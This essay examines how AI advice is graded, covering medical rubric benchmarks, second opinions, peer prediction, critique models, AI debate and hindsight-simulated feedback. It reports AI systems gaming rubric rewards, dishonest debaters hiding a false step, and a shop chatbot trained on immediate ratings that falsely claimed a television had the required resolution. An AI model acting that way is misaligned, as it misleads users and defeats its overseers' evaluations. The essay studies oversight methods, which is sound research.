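HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. The InclusionMed Collaboration, which selects and runs medical AI tests, tried it on eight recent models of varying strength and found that the standard deviation of their scores was at most four points out of 100 (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The group therefore replaced it with its successor, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026.

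The new test has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third come from doctors deliberately trying to make models fail. OpenAI also included 3.5 times as many of the hardest conversations as it otherwise would have. Scores take account of an answer's length to discourage padding. The table gives results from November 2026, on a scale of 0 to 100, for six of the ten models that ranked highest in InclusionMed's overall index.

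| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 57.5 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 |
| Median of the top ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 |

All ten models did better on communication than on clinical decisions. We would expect this if training had mostly improved what an ordinary reader can see, but the communication cases may be easier, and there are at most 32 of them. The models also tended to do worst on criteria about gathering information and asking for clarification. Meta's users seldom rewarded clarifying questions, but a professional can make asking one a scoring criterion.

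A professional's overall impression can be much more favourable than a rubric score. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, a rubric-graded test. The test is full of hard cases, so the two sets of cases differed. The doctors were also judging something different from what the rubric measures, since an answer can be safe and accurate but still leave out much of what a careful colleague would have included.

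### Turning a rubric into a training signal

A rubric can also replace the reward model in training, with the grader's score as the reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used HealthBench this way, training models on 4,000 of the conversations and keeping the other 1,000 for testing.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways of calculating the reward, which resemble the two kinds of professional review. In the explicit version, the grader checks each criterion separately and the reward is a weighted sum, much like the HealthBench score. In the implicit version, the grader reads the criteria but gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, so nobody has to decide how many points each criterion is worth. The researchers then convert the mark to a scale from 0 to 1.

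An invented rubric for the pension question shows what this could change. A specialist gives 8 points for explaining that moving the pension means giving up an income for life, 6 for allowing for poor health or a badly funded scheme, 4 for comparing charges and 2 for clear next steps. She takes off 10 for recommending the move without a reason specific to the worker. Stay earns the first two items:

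(8 + 6) / 20 = 0.70

Move earns only the points for next steps and incurs the penalty:

(2 − 10) / 20 = −0.40

A common training method compares each answer's reward with the average for answers to the same question, which here is 0.15. Stay's reward is 0.55 above that average and Move's is 0.55 below, so training makes answers like Stay more likely. The lay raters who preferred the more confident answer pushed the chatbot toward answers like Move. The specialist wrote the list without seeing either answer, so the company can reuse it for every new answer to that question. Each question needs its own list, which is why HealthBench has 5,000.

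### Asking raters to imagine the consequences

A rubric accounts for the future only as far as its author considered it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) instead asked raters to think about the future as they compared answers. They took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Each request came with four replies: the most popular comment, another well-liked comment, and answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters did not know who had written each reply.

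Each rater ranked the replies to two requests, once by overall effectiveness and once by long-term benefit. For the long-term ranking, the instructions read: "Imagine they follow this advice consistently over the next few months." Raters had to consider whether the person could follow the advice, would keep following it and would continue to benefit.

The raters judged GPT-4o and GPT-5 about equally effective overall, and both clearly better than the Reddit comments. The models' lead over Reddit was larger on long-term benefit. GPT-4o was also ahead of GPT-5 on that question, though the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 49 raters compared replies that a model had revised, in some cases using earlier raters' suggestions. Revised Reddit comments came first on overall effectiveness and revised GPT-4o answers came first on long-term benefit, so which advice rated best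 depended on the question.

The extra question adds little work, and it seems to produce a somewhat different judgement. But nobody followed the advice, so the experiment can't show whether the second judgement was more accurate. Kumar and colleagues call their raters experts but admit that the word may not strictly apply. The raters were online workers who said they had jobs such as teaching, counselling, coaching or human resources. A few months would also be far too short for the pension decision. A specialist would do better to calculate the worker's income at 65, 75 and 85 under each choice than to imagine it.

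### What a list leaves out

A model in training earns points only for what someone has listed as a criterion. In the insulin example, no criterion covers whether insulin is the right next treatment for this woman, so a reply could earn all 22 points while reassuring her about a treatment she didn't need.

A model can also collect points by mentioning everything that might be on the list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how models exploit rubric scores. In its main experiments, about 90% of the criteria called for the answer to include something, and only 9% called for it to leave something out. In HealthBench, the shares were 76% and 23%. The researchers found the same patterns in HealthBench, but weaker, which they consider consistent with its better balance between the two kinds of criteria.

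Penalties can inflate scores, depending on how they are counted. In their analysis, these researchers gave credit for each fault that an answer avoided. On the insulin list, this would raise the maximum from 22 points to 32. A reply that contained nothing useful but avoided both faults would then score 10/32, or 31%, instead of zero.

Defenders of rubrics can answer that the professions faced this problem long ago and kept an overall judgement alongside the list of criteria. A legal aid reviewer can fail a firm for a pattern of bad work that no single criterion describes. Reviewers also write guides to the faults they keep finding, and the criteria change over time. A company could revise its rubrics in the same way, but only if professionals kept reading the chatbot's answers during training, because a grader model given only the list would not detect faults that the list omits.

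### When a whole profession shares a habit

Professionals may also share a mistaken convention. If most pension advisers in a country treated transfers as routine, a panel of them would probably write that assumption into its rubric. Training reviewers could strengthen such habits, because it teaches them to mark alike. The German physicians compared their marks with verdicts that a panel of experts had set beforehand, and each rating in the English scheme is meant to express the panel's shared view, but such agreement does not prove that the view is correct.

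Some professional conventions are local. When Scottish lawyers tested criteria for reviewing criminal cases, they traced their main disagreements largely to differences in knowledge and local legal culture between the reviewer and the lawyer who had handled the file. Tests of medical advice could have a similar bias. InclusionMed could identify a country for 338 of the tasks in its five tests, and the country was the United States for 318 of them. Graders using a rubric based on American practice might mark down advice that is right for a clinic with fewer drugs and machines.

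Other conventions may make money for the profession. The legal aid scheme excludes reviewers with ties to a particular firm, but checks like this can't remove an interest the whole profession shares. If pension advisers generally earn more when clients move their money, recruiting more of them as reviewers won't correct the bias.

The best reply is that written criteria can be challenged. An economist or a consumer group can read a rubric that gives points for recommending a transfer and argue that it shouldn't. The Legal Aid Agency publishes its marking sheets, and OpenAI has published HealthBench. Ten thousand lay votes for the more confident answer come with no stated reasons for a critic to dispute. But to prove a professional convention wrong, a critic would usually need evidence of how clients fared, which professional review does not supply.

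### How long experts can serve as judges

HealthBench also offers evidence on whether physicians can still improve on a model's answers. OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to some of the conversations, with or without its models' answers as a starting point. Replies written without them scored 0.13. Replies that started from the answers of September 2024 models scored 0.31, which was higher than the original answers. Replies that started from the answers of April 2025 models scored 0.48, while the models' answers alone scored 0.49.

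The 0.13 is weak evidence about the physicians' medical skill, because physicians don't usually write long chat messages and short replies score poorly on a test with so many criteria about completeness. The last comparison is harder to dismiss, because the physicians started with a full-length answer and could change anything in it. Either they found little to correct, or their corrections earned no points.

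More recent results favour the models more strongly. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a separate panel of physicians had compared physicians' answers with those of several models, including GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then available to all ChatGPT users. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on every quality it considered, including accuracy, and found fewer failures in them, such as missed warning signs. However, OpenAI designed these tests and ran them on its own models, and good writing may have swayed the panel, as it does lay readers.

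These results do not disqualify physicians as judges. People can often judge work they could not have produced, because finding a fault in an answer, given time to look, is easier than writing a better one. The doctors who helped build HealthBench Professional found cases that current models still handle badly, even though physicians' own answers scored lower than those of the best models.

Judging the advice becomes harder as its faults become rarer and subtler. A rubric can also penalize advice that is better than the specialists' own. Suppose a model's advice accounted for something about the worker's pension that specialists generally overlook, and served her better than any of theirs would. The grader would mark it down for not matching the specialists' list, and the company would see the same low score as for a mistake.

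## The case for a second, independent judgement

When a specialist gives a chatbot's answer about pensions a low mark, either the answer or the mark could be wrong, and the company cannot tell which. If the company sends the same answer to a second specialist, who does not know about the first mark, and she approves it, the company learns that at least one of them is wrong and that the answer deserves a closer look.

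The main argument for a second opinion, a further judgement of the same case by another adviser, is that it can help find mistakes without anyone knowing the right answers in advance. Suppose two specialists each sort the same 100 answers into good and bad and get 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 32 answers, including about 16 of the first specialist's 20 mistakes. The company could find those 16 by rechecking only the 32 answers, though it would find fewer mistakes if the specialists tended to go wrong on the same answers.

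Medicine has tried several ways of getting a second judgement. A patient can take her records to another doctor. In routine double reading, two specialists examine every scan or slide. A hospital can also put cases before a panel. *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* describes a weekly meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and others, where the doctor who received the referral presents the patient's case.

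| | Patient's request | Routine double reading | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases get one | Those whose patients ask | All | All new cases, or selected ones |
| Who picks the second judge | The patient or a service she uses | The screening programme | The hospital |
| Does that judge know the first opinion? | Usually | Depends on the programme | Usually |
| Who settles a disagreement | The patient | A third reader, a group or a fixed rule | The panel, by discussion |

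### Whether to hide the first opinion

Most doctors giving second opinions like to know what the first doctor thought. A randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), tested how this knowledge affects their judgement. First, 149 specialists diagnosed skin samples with no information about earlier diagnoses. At least a year later, they diagnosed the same samples again. For some samples, the researchers also showed them a colleague's real diagnosis, chosen to be more or less severe than the participant's own earlier one.

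Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own as those who saw none, and those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to lower it. The effect was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, and it led some participants to abandon correct diagnoses.

Treatment advice is open to the same influence. In *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues gave doctors invented cases and found that orthopaedic surgeons recommended an operation more often when they knew the first doctor had recommended one.

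In routine breast screening in England, two readers examine each woman's scans, and the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the decision made no difference.

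A difference of five percentage points matters because each extra agreement stops a case from reaching the people who settle disagreements. Screening centres whose software hid the first reader's decision from the second recalled slightly fewer women and found about as many cancers. Their first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women, so the centres differed in other ways too.

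Hiding the first opinion does not help if the second judge later softens her own. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026), a review of 60 publications, includes a study that interviewed 26 Dutch cancer specialists. They avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. A company could avoid this by collecting the two ratings separately and never telling either rater whose work the other had judged.

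### Which cases to send, and to whom

Second opinions cost money, so one policy is to ask for them only in worrying cases. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) compared this policy with others. The researchers had 187 pathologists each diagnose 48 skin samples independently, then combined the diagnoses in every possible way to simulate second opinions. If two pathologists disagreed, the researchers added a third diagnosis and took the majority view, or the middle diagnosis if all three differed. They counted a result as wrong if it differed from a consensus that three experienced pathologists had already reached. They deliberately included many difficult samples, which is why the error rates are high.

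| Policy | Wrong | Too severe | Too mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pathologist | 47.9% | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Second opinion on every sample | 44.8% | 3.1% | 41.7% |
| Only when the first pathologist wants one | 45.5% | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Only when the first diagnosis is invasive melanoma | 48.5% | 3.8% | 44.7% |
| One general pathologist | 52.8% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| General pathologist, then skin specialists | 40.7% | 3.3% | 37.4% |
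| One skin specialist | 40.5% | 6.5% | 34.0% |
| Skin specialists throughout | 36.7% | 3.8% | 33.0% |

Checking only the alarming diagnoses did not reduce errors overall. It corrected some that were too severe, but it could not catch a melanoma that the first pathologist had called harmless, and it sometimes overturned a correct diagnosis of cancer. A company would have the same problem if it rechecked only the chatbot answers that its first rater disliked. It would correct some unfairly low ratings of good advice, but miss all the bad advice that the rater had approved.

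Getting a second opinion only when the first pathologist wanted one worked nearly as well as getting one for every diagnosis, and pathologists wanted one for only 43% of diagnoses. Lay raters may be worse at knowing when they need help. The office worker who is convinced by a confident answer about pensions has no obvious reason to ask for another view.

The choice of judge mattered more than the number of judges. A single skin specialist did about as well as a general pathologist backed by specialists. A company with few pension specialists might therefore do better to have them judge answers first than to use them as a second check on lay raters. Second opinions also improved pathologists' consistency more than their accuracy. The chance that two final diagnoses of the same sample would match rose from 54.8% to 64.3%, while the error rate fell by only three points.

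The person who picks the second judge can also influence the answer. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of 12 studies, found that patients who sought their own second opinion typically got it from another surgeon, while doctors usually referred patients to a team and insurers relied on people who were not surgeons. The two opinions agreed on whether surgery was necessary in 0% to 83% of cases, depending on the study.

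In another study that Jahanzeb reviewed, urologists recommended surgery to 71% of men with prostate cancer at the first opinion and 91% at the second, including men with low-risk disease. By contrast, in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023) looked at 42 patients at a large New York cancer centre whose treatment plans reviewers judged to have changed for the better. The second opinion removed or reduced surgery for 21 of them and added or extended it for 6. Someone seeking a second view on a pension transfer could likewise get quite different advice from a firm that manages investments and from an actuary who charges a flat fee.

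### Settling a disagreement

English screening centres send disagreements to a third reader or, more often, to a group. In part of the Netherlands, the programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to. That rule suits cases where missing a problem is much worse than raising a false alarm. For the pension question, a cautious company could let its chatbot recommend giving up a guaranteed income only if both specialists approved. If the answers are meant for training, the company could also send the disputed pairs to a third specialist or leave them out.

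Someone who seeks a second opinion has to settle any disagreement herself. Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues studied a service in which specialists reviewed patients' documents without meeting them (*Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, 2020). About 60% of the patients who later reported their choice had followed the second opinion, and 40% had sought yet another one.

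### How often second opinions differ

Jahanzeb reports that second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in up to 69% of cases, which is the top of the 12% to 69% range in an earlier review. Much of the spread arises because researchers studied different patients and counted different things as a change. In the German service, which mostly dealt with knees, spines, hips and shoulders, specialists did not confirm 65% of the original treatment recommendations. Patients who seek a second opinion often already doubt the first, so these rates do not measure how often doctors would disagree about an ordinary patient.

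Some second opinions differ because they rest on new evidence. *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* (Heeg, Civil and colleagues, 2019) compared both opinions for 470 patients who had not yet started treatment. The opinions differed for 45.3% of them, and for 29.1% the difference was major, such as drug treatment before surgery instead of surgery first. Among patients who had additional scans at the second hospital, 51.3% got a different opinion, compared with 37.2% of the others. Similarly, a second pension specialist who has seen the scheme's accounts is effectively judging a different case from one who has seen only the chat.

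The numbers are also easy to misread. The systematic review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reports that differences between opinions could have had a major effect on patients in up to 58% of cases. That figure comes from a study of 188 lung cancer patients, which found 91 discrepancies, 53 of them potentially major. The 58% is therefore a share of the discrepancies, and the share of patients who had a potentially major one was much lower.

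### Which opinion was right

Most of these studies only compare one opinion with another. All 33 studies in Greenfield and colleagues' review were observational, and none had a control group. Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues went further by asking what difference the second opinion would make to the patient. Their reviewers expected it to help 42 of 120 patients and harm 2, one of whom had a bleed from the tumour while waiting. But the reviewers worked at the hospital that had given the second opinions, and the researchers told them to judge the likely outcomes without looking up the actual ones.

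A few studies did follow patients. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, tracked the results of 99,013 Dutch breast scans for about two years. Two readers judged each scan without knowing each other's decision, and the programme recalled every woman either of them flagged.

| | Women recalled | Had cancer | False alarms |
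|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 2,928 | 616 | 2,312 |
| Added by the second reader | 612 | 82 | 530 |

When only the second reader was concerned, the extra recalls found 82 cancers that the first reader had missed, with between six and seven false alarms for each cancer found. Some of the cancers were small, slow-growing tumours that might never have caused harm.

*Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* (Sawan, Rebeiz and colleagues, 2017) compared original and specialist second reports on 72 scans of lymphoma patients with the stage of disease that doctors settled on after considering each patient's whole record and at least a year of follow-up. The second reports matched that stage for 56 scans, and the original reports for 40. The two reports differed in 32 cases, and the second was right in only 18 of them. These totals imply that the first report was right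 in two of the 32, that neither was right in at least twelve, and that when the reports agreed, they were right 38 times out of 40.

These figures support the idea that disagreement shows where to look for errors, and show why it is unsafe simply to accept the second answer. However, the specialists had seen the original reports, and the doctors who set the standard may have relied on the specialists' work. Sawan and colleagues cite four other studies in which specialist second readings were right in 83% to 94% of disputed cases.

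The best evidence on outcomes comes from childbirth. *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial in 34 Latin American hospitals with 149,276 deliveries. In half of the hospitals, a doctor planning a non-emergency caesarean had to get a second opinion first. The caesarean rate fell by 7.3% relative to the other hospitals, far less than the 25% the researchers had hoped for. Mothers and babies fared about as well in both groups, so some of the operations the policy prevented were probably unnecessary. In the German service, by contrast, patients who followed the second opinion were no more satisfied with the result of their treatment than those who did not, though this comparison was not randomised.

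### Paying for honest reports

A company that pays raters for each judgement gives them little reason to think hard, and it cannot pay them for being right if nobody knows the right answer. Economists have worked out ways to base payment on other raters' reports instead.

One is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Suppose half of a chatbot's pension answers are good. A good answer looks sound to 75% of raters, and a bad one to 25%. If an answer looks unsound to Ann, there is a 75% chance that it is bad, and so the chance that it looks sound to another rater, Ben, is

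0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%

If it had looked sound to her, the chance would have been 62.5%. The company does this calculation for her. It converts her report into a probability p that Ben will say "sound", then awards her 100 × (1 − (b − p)²) points, where b is 1 if he says it and 0 if he does not. If Ben is honest, Ann can expect about 77 points for truthfully reporting "unsound" and about 70 for reporting "sound".

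But if all raters agree to say "sound" every time, without reading anything, they each get about 86 points. A rater does best by being honest only if the others are honest too. The company also has to know the percentages in advance.

Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes the need for those percentages by asking raters two questions: which answer is better, and what share of raters will choose each one. A rater who chooses answer k scores

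$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here x̄ is the share of raters who chose an answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it, y is the rater's own prediction, and α sets the weight of the second part. The first part rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

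Suppose 40% of raters choose Stay, but the average prediction was 25%. On the first part of the score, each Stay voter gets ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and each Move voter gets ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. On the second part, a Stay voter who predicted 30% for Stay loses 0.02, and a Move voter who predicted 10% for Stay loses 0.31. With α set to 1, their totals are 0.45 and −0.53.

The scheme encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who prefers Stay will usually expect more support for it than someone who prefers Move, so she should expect Stay to get more support than the average prediction. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if there are many raters, the others are honest, and they all start from the same background beliefs.

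In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same two questions to look for the correct answer. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it isn't also tend to know that others will get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than people predicted. In the pension case, the same method could reveal a minority of informed raters. If no rater understands pensions, the company will get answers that are honest but mistaken.

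*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models, scoring a model's answer by how much it helped to predict other models' answers. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive, even though the model that calculated the scores was about sixty times smaller. Language models used as ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

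### A model that writes the criticism

A second judge can also help the rater by pointing out what to check. In critique-assisted rating, the chatbot writes an answer, then another model, or the same one with different instructions, lists specific faults and the passages where they occur. The rater checks whether each criticism holds before rating the answer. The company can also train the critic by rewarding it for finding faults that raters confirm.

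A critic might point out that the answer recommending moving the pension leaves yearly charges out of the projected balance at 65. The office worker could not have judged the whole recommendation, but she can see whether the projection mentions charges. She may still not know how much they matter.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a model helped people evaluating summaries find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws that their critiques left out.

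In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a language model to find mistakes in computer code. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human programmers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as it did alone. Programmers can often check whether a bug is real by running the code, but pension advice has no equivalent test.

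### Two models that argue before a judge

When there is only one critic, nobody challenges its criticism. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The models take turns, and each can attack what the other has said. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The central hypothesis is that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

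In the pension case, one model would argue for staying and the other for moving. The second might argue that the lump sum will grow to be worth more than the guaranteed income. If the first replies that this assumes growth of 8% a year, the second has to defend that number or drop it. In a good debate, exchanges like this narrow the dispute to a point the judge can settle.

Early tests of debate were discouraging. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) tested it on difficult questions about long texts and found no benefit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that it did help when human debaters quoted from a text the judges could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

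In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, extended the test to mathematics, coding and other subjects. Debate again helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable.

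The pension question has both kinds of gap. The worker's documents contain facts that a debater can quote, but not the answer to whether she should move her money. The experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) was closer to this situation. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many already had strong views. They judged more accurately after hearing two AI models argue opposite sides than after talking to one. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because these claims had answers they could look up.

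### When the critic is the one who misleads

A confident critic can mislead a rater just as a confident answer can. If the critic wrongly attacks the advice to stay and the office worker believes it, her rating will be worse than it would have been without the critic. Training could make this more common, because a critic rewarded for convincing her can earn that reward without being right.

Part of the reply is to reward critics only for claims that someone can check. Another part is to reward them for finding real problems and penalise them for false alarms, though someone then has to identify the false alarms.

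Defenders of debate answer that a misleading critic is most dangerous when nobody opposes it, and some evidence supports them. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones and found that greater skill made debates more accurate but single advisers more misleading. Khan and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, apparently because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side.

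Debate has a weakness of its own, which researchers call obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater breaks its case into many plausible steps, at least one of which is false. Its honest opponent can be sure that the conclusion is wrong but still be unable to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate to deal with this. One model breaks the argument into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the error. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that small errors in those estimates do not change the conclusion. A pension decision may not meet that condition if the two options are close, because slightly different assumptions about growth or life expectancy could reverse the answer.

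## The case for waiting for the consequences, or simulating them

When the office worker rates the advice to move her pension, she does not know how the money will grow, so she has to base her rating on a forecast of her life at 75. The chatbot influences that forecast, because its answer includes a projected balance. If more optimistic projections earn better ratings, training will make the chatbot's projections more optimistic, whatever later happens to the money.

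A hindsight rating is one the user gives after seeing a real or simulated consequence of the advice. For example, a woman who is given a projection at 52 of her income at 75 will eventually know her actual income, whatever the projection was. Supporters of hindsight ratings distrust any opinion formed when the advice is given, even a specialist's, because the specialist is also forecasting. The difficulty is that developers can't wait 23 years for an outcome before training a chatbot.

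### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put the argument in mathematical form and built a training method on it, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They measure advice by what happens to the person afterwards:

$$U = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here s is the state of the world at time t, a is what the person does, r is how good that is for her, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later years less weight. They then distinguish two ways of estimating U when a conversation ends:

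$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here z is the worker's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on z. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. In the foresight value, s comes from her own beliefs, b, which the chatbot has just influenced. In the hindsight value, s comes from a world model, a simulator that predicts what would happen. The simulator's information, z<sup>W</sup>, need not include the conversation. Both formulas include z because her state of mind determines what she does next.

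Suppose that moving the pension makes her 10 points better off than leaving it where it is if markets grow strongly, and 20 points worse off if they do not. In the simulator, strong growth has a 40% chance, but the chatbot has persuaded her that the chance is 90%.

Foresight value of moving: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

Hindsight value of moving: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8

With immediate ratings, the chatbot gains by raising her estimate from 40% to 90%. With hindsight ratings, it gains nothing by doing so, because the simulator's input doesn't include the chatbot's sales pitch. Even an inexact simulator would rank the two options correctly in this example, as long as it put the chance of strong growth below two-thirds.

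Liang and colleagues correctly conclude that even a flawed simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to distort anyone's predictions, but training can still teach the chatbot to exploit the simulator's flaws. If the simulator overestimates growth for everyone, a chatbot that recommends moving will score well without misleading anybody.

### How far ahead the rater has to see

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues prove a result about raters who see only part of the future. Suppose a rater compares two courses of events, A and B, after seeing N steps of each. R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are their total values, and σ is the same S-shaped function that links scores to choices in an ordinary reward model. The chance that she prefers A then lies within the range

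$$\sigma\left(\beta\left[R_A - R_B \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}\right]\right)$$

β measures how reliably she picks the better one, and r̄ and r̲ are the best and worst values a single step can have. The term after ± is the most the unseen steps could add or take away. It shrinks as N grows, so a rater who sees far enough ahead chooses almost as if she had seen everything.

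For a pension, "far enough" is a long time. Suppose each year is worth between 0 and 1 point and γ is 0.95, so that a whole future is worth at most 20 points. After two years, the years not yet seen could still shift the comparison by up to 17.1 points. The figure falls to 5.8 after 23 years, at age 75, and to 1.5 after 50 years. The theorem therefore gives little support to ratings collected after a year or two.

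The proof also assumes that the rater, apart from random errors, values what she sees correctly. It therefore leaves out outcome bias, the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. The bound covers only the steps she has not seen, so it excludes mistakes in the steps that a simulator shows her.

### A shop assistant trained in hindsight

For the main experiment, Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop. A customer wants a product, such as a television, with one essential feature. The shop has three models, each with a price and eight listed features. The chatbot can see the list, but the customer has to ask. Training then runs as follows:

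1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions and recommends a product.
2. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer and decides what to buy, if anything.
3. The simulator, which is the same large model, reveals whether the purchase has the essential feature.
4. The simulated customer compares this visit with a visit to a second shop and picks the better one.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 such choices.

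A second chatbot learned from choices that the simulated customer made before step 3, which is how companies usually collect ratings.

The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility. It is −1 if the purchase lacks the essential feature and 0 if she buys nothing. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. If the two televisions with the resolution she needs cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

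These results are for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, which the researchers trained with a reward model. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Customer's satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B without a reward model. The version trained on immediate ratings told one customer that a $1,010 television had the 8K resolution she required, and she bought it, but the list gave no resolution for that television. The version trained on ratings given in hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K resolution. The last row of the table supports the claim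 that a rough simulator is still useful, at least in this shop.

The researchers found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, to recommend restaurants and online courses. Training in the shop also affected answers on other subjects. On the question-answering part of a test for made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 before training, 0.38 after training on immediate ratings and 0.52 after training on hindsight ratings.

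Two hundred people then tried the shop themselves. Each got one shopping task and one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, whose answers the researchers had generated in advance. Participants asked about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

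| | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally when the conversation ended, and the chatbots' scores differed only in the second rating. Immediate ratings were correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no significant correlation among people who used the other one. It seems that an immediate rating can be a fair guide to how useful an honest chatbot is, but stop being one after the chatbot has been trained to maximize it.

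The training data came from a language model, so the researchers also checked whether the model rated as people do. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the model always preferred the same shop as the majority, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

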